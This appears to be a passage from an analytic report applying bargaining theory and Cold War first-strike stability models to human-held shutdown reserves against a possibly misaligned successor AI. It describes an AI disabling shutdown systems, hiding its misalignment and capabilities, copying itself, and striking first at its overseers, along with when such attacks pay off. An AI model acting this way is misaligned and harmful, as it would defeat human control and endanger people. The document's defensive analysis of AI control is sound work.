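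A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace either. Saklakov describes a game with two equilibria, one where neither side attacks and one where both do, and warns that humans who distrust even an aligned AI may attack first. He notes that an AI expecting imminent shutdown would have a higher Δ, but he keeps Δ fixed, which leaves out Schelling's multiplier. The AI described earlier, which tolerates a 1% risk of shutdown per step but not 5%, has a negative Δ until frightened officials raise the risk. The theorem assumes each side knows the other's incentives, yet Saklakov argues that checking an AI's incentives may be computationally intractable.

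### Why both sides should prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon set out the bargaining model of war in 1995. Its players can make each other offers, unlike Saklakov's. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, applies the model to AI.

In the general model, side A wins a war with probability p, and the war destroys a proportion d of resources worth 1. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to side B. In Goldstein's example, A has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, so each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both should prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. The width of this range always equals d, so a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides should prefer.

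Now suppose A is an AI, and humans acquire a reserve that cuts the AI's chance of winning a war to 30%. War is then worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humans, so humans can insist on a larger share. If both sides agree about these numbers and can trust each other's promises, the reserve changes the terms of the peace without causing a war. Goldstein thinks both conditions are especially likely to fail between humans and AIs.

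### Disagreement about who would win

With d at 0.2, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 25 percentage points. For example, if the AI puts its chance at 0.7 and humans put it at 0.4, the AI will want at least 0.56 of the resources and humans will want at least 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than the total available.

Goldstein gives many reasons why AI strength is hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have no past war to learn from, biological weapons may not affect AIs at all, and people have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals. This uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, since both sides might be equally unsure. But Goldstein also expects AIs and humans to analyze evidence differently and to bluff. Many people may assume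 that AIs will never be more than docile servants. Someone who is certain that humans would win will demand a share of at least 0.8, and an AI that gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning will refuse.

Officials could easily misjudge a reserve in this way. They might base their demands on a shutdown system that the successor has already found and disabled. The successor would have good reason to refuse their terms, but it couldn't explain why without revealing the sabotage and therefore its misalignment. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and wargames involving AI. A realistic test would give officials a better idea of whether the reserve works, but if the successor could watch, it might also learn how to defeat the reserve.

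### Shifting power and the bargain over an off switch

Two sides can agree about their odds of winning a war today and still fight because they expect those odds to change. Goldstein describes two rounds of bargaining in which the winner of a war in the first round also takes the resources of the second.

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 90% chance in the next round, and that a war now would destroy 20% of the resources in both rounds. If humans fight now, they expect 0.56 of each round's resources, or 1.12 in total. If they make peace, the AI could offer them everything in the first round but would need to offer only 0.08 in the second, for a total of 1.08, so humans do better to fight. Peace would be better for both sides if the AI promised humans 0.15 in the second round and kept its promise, but by then nothing would force it to.

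Goldstein expects AIs to gain power through more data and computing, through sudden new abilities, and by helping to improve AI themselves. He cites a later paper by Fearon in which rational rivals can often reach a bargain during a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. Without a cap, humans may attack before the AI becomes too strong, or the AI may anticipate this and attack them first.

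A new reserve shifts power toward humans and gives the AI the same kind of motive. Goldstein argues that people who persuade an AI to accept an off switch have persuaded it to become weaker. He compares such bargains to the dispute over the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive advantage. If an off switch cut the AI's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, the smallest share it would accept rather than fight would fall from 0.4 to 0.16. Humans might promise not to use their added power to renegotiate, but the AI would have as much reason to doubt them as they had to doubt the AI.

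Designers of a joint successor could avoid this negotiation by installing the reserve before the handover, while the AI has no power to refuse. Adding to the reserve later would be riskier, even if the additions made it more survivable once finished. The designers would also have to bargain with each other over who controls the reserve, because a government that held the only off switch could threaten the enforcer its rival relied on for protection.

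### Mistakes and escalation

Humans might also use the reserve by accident. *The strategy of conflict* describes a warning system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. Schelling argues that, for a given budget, guarding against one error generally makes the other more likely.

People watching a successor for signs of revolt would face the same choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the AI is preparing an attack, and its monitors would detect 90% of such preparations. If they would also raise a false alarm in 2% of the years when no attack is coming, about 69% of alarms would be false. An AI that knew this would have reason to fear a shutdown even if it had no plans to attack. A survivable reserve would help by giving people time to check an alarm before acting, since rushed decisions are more likely to be wrong. Goldstein worries that AIs could force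 humans to decide very quickly.

If a successor attacked the reserve, it is unclear whether the fighting would stop there. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Following Schelling, Goldstein argues that human enemies coordinate on limits through focal points, conspicuous stopping places such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. But AIs may have no cities or civilians for us to spare in return for sparing ours, and their data centers may be inside human cities.

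Among other proposals, Goldstein adapts an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and suggests publishing a price list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. If the AI destroyed a city, humans would destroy the matching cluster. To carry out such a threat, a reserve would need to survive the first attack and be able to hit some targets while leaving others alone, so a single switch that turns off the whole successor would not be enough.

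### When the AI is far stronger than humans

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because conflict destroys less as the gap in power grows. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, it would accept no settlement that left humans more than 2%. A successor that controlled the weapons of two rival blocs might have close to this advantage from its first day, unless the reserve gave humans a real chance of winning or made war much more destructive.

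Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect the danger of mutual first strikes to come before AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans. They think people could not stop a determined AI after that. Before then, humans might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect humans to shut it down. Both might have an incentive to strike first even if they preferred to cooperate. The paper makes this point briefly, without a model, and cites Goldstein for it, so it adds little independent support.

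Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would attack each other over AI. Even unjustified fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues note that such complacency could reduce the risk of preventive war while leading states to underestimate a rogue AI. They also reject the idea that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. If they are right, a reserve that only cut the power to known data centers would be nearly useless against a superintelligence.

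Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how well humans would fare if they reached a peaceful bargain with AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans this may be less than they had before AI. If the AI doesn't care about humans, they stay as well off as before only while they have enough leverage, either because the AI depends on what they supply or because they can seriously damage its interests.

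In Mohseni's model, θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help, and γ is the cost that humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's greatest possible output. If humans need a share x of all resources to be as well off as before, the AI will leave them that much only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose humans' share of output under peace, x, is 0.2, and the AI would keep 95% of its productivity without them. To deter an attack, humans must be able to reduce the AI's output by more than 15%. If the AI doesn't need humans at all, that threshold rises to 20%.

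A reserve is one way to impose such costs, and it becomes the only leverage humans have once the AI no longer depends on them. Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to impose costs for this reason. But the damage a reserve can do has to grow with the AI's output. A reserve that could destroy a fifth of the successor's output at the handover could destroy only a fiftieth after output had grown tenfold. An AI that shares resources only because humans threaten it would also be better off without those humans, so it still has a motive to remove the reserve.

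Mohseni assumes that AIs become more independent and harder to hurt as they become more capable. Humans would keep what they have if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. The paper is more directly useful for deciding when to use a fallback. In Mohseni's model, aligned and misaligned AIs both hide their abilities if humans would halt any AI they found to be highly capable and a capable AI loses little by hiding them. Officials who treated concealment as proof of misalignment might then shut down an AI that meant no harm.

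### Giving AI systems something to lose

Another way to discourage a first strike is to make peace more valuable to the AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose doing this through law. They argue that humans and AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Reassurance could prevent a war caused only by mutual fear, but it would not be enough here, because each side would attack even an opponent it knew to be peaceful.

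Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. Economic rights would allow a long series of small trades, and they expect the gains from these to far exceed the gains from war. If trade were worth 1 a year to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, all its trade from now on would be worth 10, and it would not go to war as long as war was worth less than 10.

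This reason weakens if the AI stops needing what humans sell. If trade were worth only 0.2 a year, the total would fall to 2. Mohseni makes this objection and points out that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans. Property could also make an AI stronger, since it could spend its earnings on computing power. Goldstein treats such shifts in power as a cause of war.

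Contracts and property rights protect people because a third party enforces them, but a joint successor would be the enforcer itself. To enforce their rights against it, humans would again need a reserve of power that it did not control.

Legal rights might be more useful for limiting how humans use that reserve. Governments follow due process when they imprison people, and they could also require evidence and an independent review before anyone shut the successor down. A peaceful AI would then have less reason to fear being shut down by mistake. But the review would take time, so it would be safe only if the reserve could survive an attack during the review.

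## The nuclear record on vulnerable forces and first strikes

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each worried that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear weapons before it could use them. American analysts worked out in some detail which kinds of weapons made such an attack more tempting. Their results are useful for designing a reserve, although they concern two states with similar forces and have never been tested by a nuclear war.

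### Exposed bombers

Under American war plans in the early 1950s, bombers would move to overseas bases near the Soviet Union before attacking. A 1954 RAND Corporation study led by Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on those bases. It recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling.

Wohlstetter argued in a 1959 article that owning many bombs doesn't deter an enemy by itself. The weapons have to survive the attack, someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons have to reach their targets and get past the enemy's defenses. A human reserve would face similar hurdles. Protecting its hardware would achieve little if a first strike also cut off the people authorized to use it. If the reserve had to clear five hurdles, with an 80% chance at each, it would work only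 about a third of the time.

*Stability*, a 1958 US government paper, used a mathematical model to calculate the results of surprise attack and retaliation between missile forces, in order to judge proposals for inspection.

### The costs of going first and going second

American planners usually judged whether their forces deterred the Soviet Union by comparing what it would lose by starting a war with what it would lose by staying at peace, which was nothing. But a leader in a crisis may not believe that peace is still possible. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) proposed a more demanding test, which compares what a country would lose by striking first with what it could lose by waiting if the enemy struck first.

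Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, explained the method in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. His group began by working through a first strike target by target. The attacker hits targets in order of return per weapon, starting with submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos. It attacks submarine patrol areas last, because doing so uses many weapons for little result. At each step, the analysts recorded how many weapons each side had left.

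In a 1989 report, Kent and Thaler turned these figures into an index. They defined the cost of a war to one side as

C = D_self + λ(1 − D_other).

D_self is the share that the side loses of what it values, D_other is the share its enemy loses, and λ is how much the side minds leaving the enemy undamaged. Kent set λ at 0.3, assuming that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about destroying the other. If each side loses 70%, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

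Kent and Thaler divided each side's cost of striking first, C₁, by its cost of striking second, C₂, then multiplied the American and Soviet ratios to get an index. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first. An index near 0 means that at least one side could avoid almost all the cost of the war by striking first.

The ratio C₁/C₂ is also the threshold for attacking. A side that waits incurs C₂ only if the enemy strikes, so striking first is better once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack exceeds C₁/C₂. The table applies the method to three invented cases in which both sides have identical forces.

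| Forces on both sides | Damage to the first striker | Damage to its victim | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to destroy | 85% | 90% | 0.88 | 0.945 | 0.87 |
| Partly exposed | 50% | 90% | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Mostly exposed | 10% | 90% | 0.13 | 1.17 | 0.01 |

If the forces are hard to destroy, a leader should strike first only when at least 93% sure that the enemy will attack. If the forces are mostly exposed, that threshold falls to 11%.

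Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the real forces of the late 1980s. Even on an ordinary day, enough weapons would have survived a first strike that going first would have done little to protect the attacker. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the kinds of weapons and the way each side deployed them mattered more than the total.

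### Silos, mobile missiles and submarines

In the 1980s, the United States put 50 M-X missiles, with ten warheads each, into fixed silos. If an attacker had aimed two warheads at each silo, and each warhead had a 70% chance of destroying its target, the attacker would have used 100 warheads to destroy about 455 of the 500. Had the 500 warheads been on single-warhead missiles in separate silos, the attacker would have needed 1,000 warheads to do the same damage, and would have used up its own arsenal faster than it destroyed its enemy's. Kent concludes in his RAND memoir that the M-X deployment reduced first-strike stability because it concentrated more of America's nuclear power on a small number of targets.

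Kent had argued since the early 1960s that treaties should limit the total destructive power of each side's missiles rather than their number. With an allowance of 800 units, a country could build 100 missiles of eight units each or 800 missiles of one unit. He expected both sides to prefer the small missiles, since the enemy's 800 units would then have to cover 800 targets instead of 100. American and Soviet negotiators limited the number of missiles instead, partly because silos are easy to count.

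A missile can also survive because the enemy doesn't know exactly where it is. In one of Kent's examples, missiles could be anywhere within a permitted area of 3,000 square kilometers, and each attacking missile destroyed everything within 3.5. If 400 attacking missiles hit the area, about 63% of the missiles there would survive, and if 1,000 hit it, about 31% would. His figures fit the formula

σ = e^(−na/A),

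where n is the number of attacking missiles, a is the area each one destroys and A is the permitted area. Doubling the permitted area would raise the 31% to about 56%. Inspectors would prefer a small area because it is easier to check, but Kent warned that too small an area would leave the missiles unable to survive.

Submarines are hard to find in the open ocean. The US Navy sent its first nuclear-missile submarine on patrol in 1960, and by mid-1983 about 5,200 of America's 10,200 strategic warheads were on submarines. The Soviet Union kept only about 1,800 of its 8,700 on submarines and relied more on silos. But a submarine in port is the most attractive target, so a treaty that cut the number of submarines without raising the share at sea could weaken stability.

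Contrary to a common view, Kent's calculations suggested that putting forces on alert early in a crisis, by sending submarines to sea and readying bombers, would make war less likely, because the enemy would gain less by attacking. He still preferred forces that were safe every day, since they required no decision in a crisis. That preference seems even wiser for a reserve against an AI, since a successor that noticed a late dispersal might attack before the dispersal was finished.

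### Why a partial defense can be worse than none

In 1983, President Reagan proposed a defense against ballistic missiles, and its supporters argued that it would make the nuclear balance more stable. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that a nationwide defense built by either superpower to counter the other's missiles would generally reduce stability. They thought that a defense just large enough to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country might be harmless, but that the first phase of the American plan seemed to exceed that level.

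A worked example in Kent's memoir shows why. The United States has 2,000 warheads in silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union has 6,000 in silos, most of them accurate enough to destroy American silos, and 1,000 at sea. Each side can intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys about 60% of the American silos, leaving the United States with 800 warheads in silos and 3,000 at sea. Soviet defenses can stop all 3,800, so the Soviet Union escapes missile damage. If it waited, an American first strike could send more warheads than its defenses could stop. The United States cannot avoid damage by striking first. Soviet defenses would stop every warhead it aimed at the silos, and 3,200 Soviet warheads would get through American defenses in reply.

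Defenses are dangerous at intermediate levels, where they can't stop a full attack but can stop retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. If neither side has defenses, striking first does little to protect either of them, and if both have nearly perfect defenses, neither needs to strike first. Kent recalls showing a chart of the dangerous region to a senior official in the defense program, who pointed to the middle of it and said, "This is where we want to be."

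The same pattern could arise between a successor and a reserve. Suppose that humans have ten shutdown devices, that any one of them can stop the AI, and that a first strike would destroy seven. An AI that can't block any device gains nothing by striking, because the remaining three will still stop it. An AI that can block all ten has no need to strike. But an AI that can block four has a reason to strike, because it could then block the three surviving devices, whereas if it waits, there are six it can't block. A successor could therefore have most to gain from attacking when it can block fewer than half of the devices, a level that officials might find reassuring.

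### How much a first strike has to be worth

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for the moment at which a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile. A strike succeeds with probability π and brings the attacker a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. Preparing it costs I, and staying at peace is worth 0. The attacker is indifferent when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so it strikes only if the prize exceeds

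V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

If I is 0, D is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, V* is 100, so the prize has to be worth as much as the damage the attacker risks. V* falls to about 11 if π is 0.9, and to about 1 if π is 0.99. The threatened damage is the same in all three cases, but it deters less as the attacker becomes surer of avoiding it. To restore a threshold of 100 when π is 0.9, the defender would have to threaten nine times as much damage. If a first strike is 90% likely to destroy a reserve, protecting the reserve better will usually be easier than increasing the threatened damage that much.

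Tan's formula assumes that waiting is safe, the assumption Kent objected to. If the attacker expects to lose W by waiting, the threshold falls to [I + (1 − π)D − W]/π. With π at 0.9 and D at 100, an expected loss of 10 lowers the threshold to zero, and the attacker will strike even if there is no prize.

Tan uses the nuclear case mainly as a contrast with a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence. In that race, a misaligned AI would ruin both states, whichever deployed it. The damage D is then part of the payoff from both deploying first and holding back, so it cancels out, and a larger catastrophe doesn't make either state more cautious. A reserve could fail to deter a successor in the same way. If the AI thinks humans are just as likely to use the reserve successfully against it whether or not it attacks, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

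### The air forces destroyed in 1967

On June 5, 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours and attacked Jordanian and Syrian airfields later that day. The Arab air forces could have done Israel serious harm, but their planes were parked at airfields Israel could reach. The attack shows how much a country can gain by striking a powerful force before it leaves the ground.

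The exposed aircraft only partly explain Israel's decision. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, points out that Egypt's closure of the Strait of Tiran and Arab leaders' statements led Israel to expect an attack. Israel's borders were also hard to defend, and matching the Arab armies required calling up so many reservists that its economy could not have sustained the mobilization for long. Betts considers this the only preemptive war that was clearly right.

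Preemptive wars are rare. Betts reports that a 1995 study by Dan Reiter found only three in the past century: World War I, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 war. Governments can seldom tell whether a mobilizing opponent means to attack or is only frightened, and Betts thinks this uncertainty usually holds them back. It did not hold them back in World War I, because the great powers' war plans depended on rapid mobilization and attack. Once one of them began to mobilize, the others felt they had to follow.

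*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) gets a much higher number by also counting preventive wars. Lindley's best estimate is that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33%. Reiter's three wars would be less than 4% of that list. Lindley counts as preemptive or preventive any war that a state content with the existing order started against a state that wanted to change it, and his data can't separate the two types.

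For a fallback, the higher figure is probably the better guide, because an AI's main reason to destroy a dormant reserve is preventive. Lindley also found that the states starting these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, and he reads this as a sign of desperation. If AIs behaved similarly, a still fairly weak successor that expected humans to shut it down might be more dangerous than its weakness suggested.

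### Vulnerable forces that nobody attacked

Some potent but vulnerable forces did not provoke an attack. In the early 1950s, several prominent Americans, including the secretary of the navy, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew. In the 1960s, officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities. The United States attacked neither, although both targets were far more vulnerable then than they later became.

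Betts thinks waiting was wise. Stalin died within a few years of the first proposals, and President Nixon's diplomacy turned China into a tacit ally in the early 1970s. Betts can't find a good example of a past preventive war. He doubts that even Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor succeeded, though many people think it did. Iraq still developed the ability to enrich uranium within a decade, and the strike may have spurred its weapons program instead of delaying it. A successor that destroyed one known part of a reserve might likewise alarm people into building another.

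Broader history also gives only weak support to political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that wars are more likely when technology and geography favor attack. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, judged the evidence decidedly mixed. An AI that could easily destroy a reserve might therefore be less likely to attack than the formulas imply, although the governments in these studies had many reasons for restraint that an AI might lack.

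### How much the Cold War can prove

The nuclear record is essentially one conflict, and it ended without a nuclear war. Survivable forces may have kept the peace, but so may a general fear of nuclear weapons, the lack of any strong wish for war on either side, or luck. A single conflict can't show which of these mattered most, or that the risk was small. If the chance of war had been 2% each year, the superpowers would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for forty years.

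Another objection is that leaders don't make decisions the way Kent's index assumes. Davis (1989), also at RAND, argues in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that analysts give the vulnerability of weapons too much weight relative to human behavior. Davis wrote short stories in which events led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, compared them with research on errors in reasoning, and organized the results into a decision model. Most of the paths to war involved desperation and fatalism rather than careful calculation. For example, leaders became convinced that total war was inevitable or that the enemy was almost certain to go first. Davis acknowledges that nobody can validate such models empirically.

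Davis still wanted weapons and command systems to be more survivable. He also warned against plans that depend on quickly destroying the enemy's leaders and command systems, because these plans are more likely to succeed in a first strike than in retaliation. A reserve that could stop a successor AI only by catching it unprepared would have the same fault. It would tempt officials to act early, and an AI that understood how the reserve worked would know about that temptation.

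His criticism applies most directly to the humans in a crisis with an AI, and we don't know whether it also applies to the AI. A successor that reasoned more carefully than a frightened president might follow Kent's arithmetic more closely, which would make the survivability of the reserve more important than it was in the Cold War. But training might also give an AI mistaken beliefs about human intentions, which it might hold as stubbornly as human leaders do.

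### How a successor AI differs from a rival state

A powerful but exposed force is dangerous whether or not it is nuclear. A lone shutdown switch in a known building gives an AI the same kind of opportunity that ten warheads in one silo gave an enemy, which is to remove a large threat with one strike. Humans might find it easier to spread out their fallbacks than the superpowers did to spread out their weapons, because submarines are expensive, while a stored AI is a file that people could copy to many sites. Each site would also need hardware able to run it.

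Humans and a successor AI could be much less equal in their ability to hide than the superpowers were. Both superpowers could send submarines into the same oceans, and neither could find all of the other's. A successor might run the satellites and networks that a hidden human reserve has to avoid, while copies of the AI sat unnoticed on ordinary servers. Kent's index would not show this inequality, because it multiplies the two sides' ratios. Two ratios of 0.53 give an index of about 0.28, and both sides then have a moderate reason to go first. Ratios of 0.95 for humans and 0.3 for the AI give almost the same index, but the humans then have little reason to go first, while the AI will attack once it puts the chance of a human attack above 30%.

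Copying also reduces what an AI stands to lose. If retaliation destroyed nine tenths of a country, its leaders would consider the war a catastrophe, but an AI that lost nine tenths of its data centers might care only that some copy could keep pursuing its goal. If copying cut the damage D in Tan's formula from 100 to 10, the prize needed to justify a strike with an even chance of success would also fall from 100 to 10. But the copies would still need chips and electricity, so losing most of its hardware could set an AI back by years. And if copies make the AI almost impossible to shut down, the reserve threatens it less and gives it less reason to attack, as with the weak reserve in the earlier model.

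Kent's method compares forces at a single moment, so it can't show who benefits from delay. If a successor grew stronger each year, humans would be in the position of the United States in the early Cold War, when it was stronger but expected its lead to shrink. But the case for patience would be weaker than it was with Stalin and Mao, because a misaligned AI might keep the same goals indefinitely.

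An AI may also not fear losses the way states do. Davis notes that political leaders care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their homeland. In *Variation of Strike Incentives with Damage Preferences*, Canavan found that neither side sees a net incentive to strike if both care more about preserving what they value most than about destroying the enemy's targets. A misaligned AI might have the opposite priorities.

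Raising λ from 0.3 to 3 in Kent's formula can represent an AI that cares little about punishment, because failing to damage the enemy then matters ten times as much relative to the AI's own losses. The level of fear at which it should attack drops from about 50% to 33% in the table's partly exposed case, but only from 93% to 85% when forces are hard to destroy. A survivable reserve can therefore restrain even this AI, because it still can't get much more of what it wants by striking first.

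## Declared and hidden reserves in disclosure theory and military practice

A survivable reserve can restrain a successor AI only if the AI knows about it. The Cold War calculations assumed that each side knew roughly what forces the other had. Humans could also keep a reserve secret, which would give up that restraint but prevent the AI from targeting the reserve in a first strike.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth after an American nuclear attack, but it has not yet told anyone about the machine when a rogue American general attacks. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a harder problem. The Soviets could have announced their machine without making it less effective, but some real weapons stop working once the enemy learns about them.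 For example, a cyberattack on an enemy's missiles may be useless once the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits. Green and Long call weapons and methods that depend on secrecy in this way clandestine capabilities.

A fallback might or might not still work once the successor learned of it. A missile in a deep silo would remain a threat, but a shutdown command that relied on an obscure flaw in the successor's chips could fail because the successor could fix the flaw.

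### How secrecy changes the AI's decision

The earlier model of a vulnerable reserve can show what humans gain and lose by secrecy. In that model, q is the chance that humans use the reserve if the AI waits, s is the chance that the reserve then defeats the AI, σ is the chance that the reserve survives a first strike, and f is the chance that a strike fails for other reasons. In this example, an AI wants complete control, and there is a 15% chance that a scheduled upgrade will replace it if it waits. If humans have no reserve and f is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.85 to this AI and striking is worth 0.9, so it strikes.

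Suppose humans have a reserve with s = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and q = 0.5. If the AI knows about it, waiting yields 0.85 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.595 and striking yields 0.9 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.468, so the AI waits.

If humans hide the reserve and the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that it exists, the AI estimates an expected value of 0.857 for striking and 0.825 for waiting, so it strikes. Because the reserve does exist, the AI's real chance of winning is still 0.468.

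Humans therefore win with probability 0.532 if they hide the reserve and 0.405 if they reveal it. Secrecy improves their odds because it leads the AI into a mistake, but it also guarantees that the AI attacks. Suppose people value a victory without an AI first strike at 1 and any defeat at 0. Hiding the reserve is then better only if they value a victory after a first strike at more than about 0.76. If they also value a quiet takeover at 0.2, because many of them would live through it, that threshold rises to about 0.98.

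In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American competition with China and Russia, Mahnken (2020) warns that states can make the same mistake. Rivals who discount real but classified American weapons may become confident enough to use force.

### Which secrets states choose to reveal

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states in a long peacetime competition can benefit from revealing some of their clandestine capabilities, which scholars used to assume they would nearly always hide. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could duplicate it by other means and when its rival may fail to develop countermeasures.

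Austin Long explained the reasoning behind concealing or revealing secret weapons in the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a secret weapon to make the rival back down, but unless the state gains something permanent, the rival can fix its weakness and renew the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a revelation can influence what the rival builds for many years.

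Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, this tracking gave the United States a warning of Soviet war plans that it could not easily get any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could counter it without much trouble, so they kept it secret. A spy ring in the US Navy led by John Walker revealed it to the Soviets, who developed longer-range missiles and moved their submarines close to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s, the United States had regained some of its ability to find the submarines and was confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter ones. Admirals then spoke much more openly about tracking, including to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American industrial power was too great to overcome.

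Green and Long give two shorter examples. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. It kept the program secret from the Soviets, who could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it targeted. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive change in its procedures.

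These cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The theory rests mainly on one long case study, the evidence on CANOPY WING is secondhand, and historians can't count the secrets that governments have kept successfully. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu consider the historical record uneven and often biased because most states conceal or exaggerate their power. This is partly why they turned to a formal model in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They conclude that revealing a secret weapon in a crisis can benefit a state in three situations: when it substitutes for military action, makes brinkmanship less risky, or compensates for weakness on the battlefield.

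Revealing a weapon can also teach others to build it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this danger in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a published correspondence with the two authors. The danger would matter for a joint successor if the reserve relied on a general method of attacking AI systems, because the successor could turn that method against the older AIs that humans hoped to use as replacements.

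Under Green and Long's two tests, humans with several unrelated fallbacks could justify revealing one, preferably one that the successor couldn't counter quickly. The second test would be much harder to pass than it was in the Cold War, when the United States could count on slow Soviet officials and poor Soviet shipyards. A successor might rewrite its own software within hours, so humans should probably keep secret any fallback that depends on a software flaw. It would be better to announce a fallback that the AI could counter only through slow physical work, such as excavating a mountain.

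### The Soviet retaliation system that nobody announced

The Soviet Union did build something like Kubrick's machine, and kept it secret. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article (Blair, 1993), told Americans that Soviet designers had devised the system in the 1970s so that a sudden nuclear attack could not paralyze their arsenal. On November 13, 1984, the Soviets exercised the system, which they called Perimeter, firing two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the launches looked like an ordinary test.

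According to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, Soviet leaders who feared an attack could give advance permission to launch. Duty officers in deep bunkers could then act if sensors detected nuclear explosions on the ground and all communications failed. They would fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. In Blair's article, the missiles would launch automatically once the top commanders were dead, so accounts differ on how much the system left to people.

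An American president who had never heard of Perimeter might have thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Perimeter made that belief less accurate, but couldn't change it while the system stayed secret. In a war, the United States would have been like the AI that strikes because it thinks there is only a 10% chance that a real reserve exists. The comparison is imperfect because American leaders already had good reason to fear the Soviet missiles they knew about. Keeping one command system secret therefore weakened Soviet deterrence less than keeping a lone reserve secret would weaken human deterrence of an AI.

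In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two people with knowledge of the program said Perimeter was built for a different reason, which was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who was sure his country could retaliate after a surprise attack had less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning.

A hidden reserve could calm human officials in the same way. In the earlier example of mutual fear, a survivable reserve let humans tolerate a higher chance of an AI attack before striking first. Only the humans need to know about the reserve for this to work. But the AI would be as quick to attack as before, since it would still expect a surprise attack to succeed.

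The officials who might order a preemptive attack would have to know about the hidden reserve. Green and Long report that very few American officials have a full picture of their country's secret programs. In some classified war games, players hear only that a secret weapon exists and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A president who first learned about a reserve during a crisis might not trust it enough to wait.

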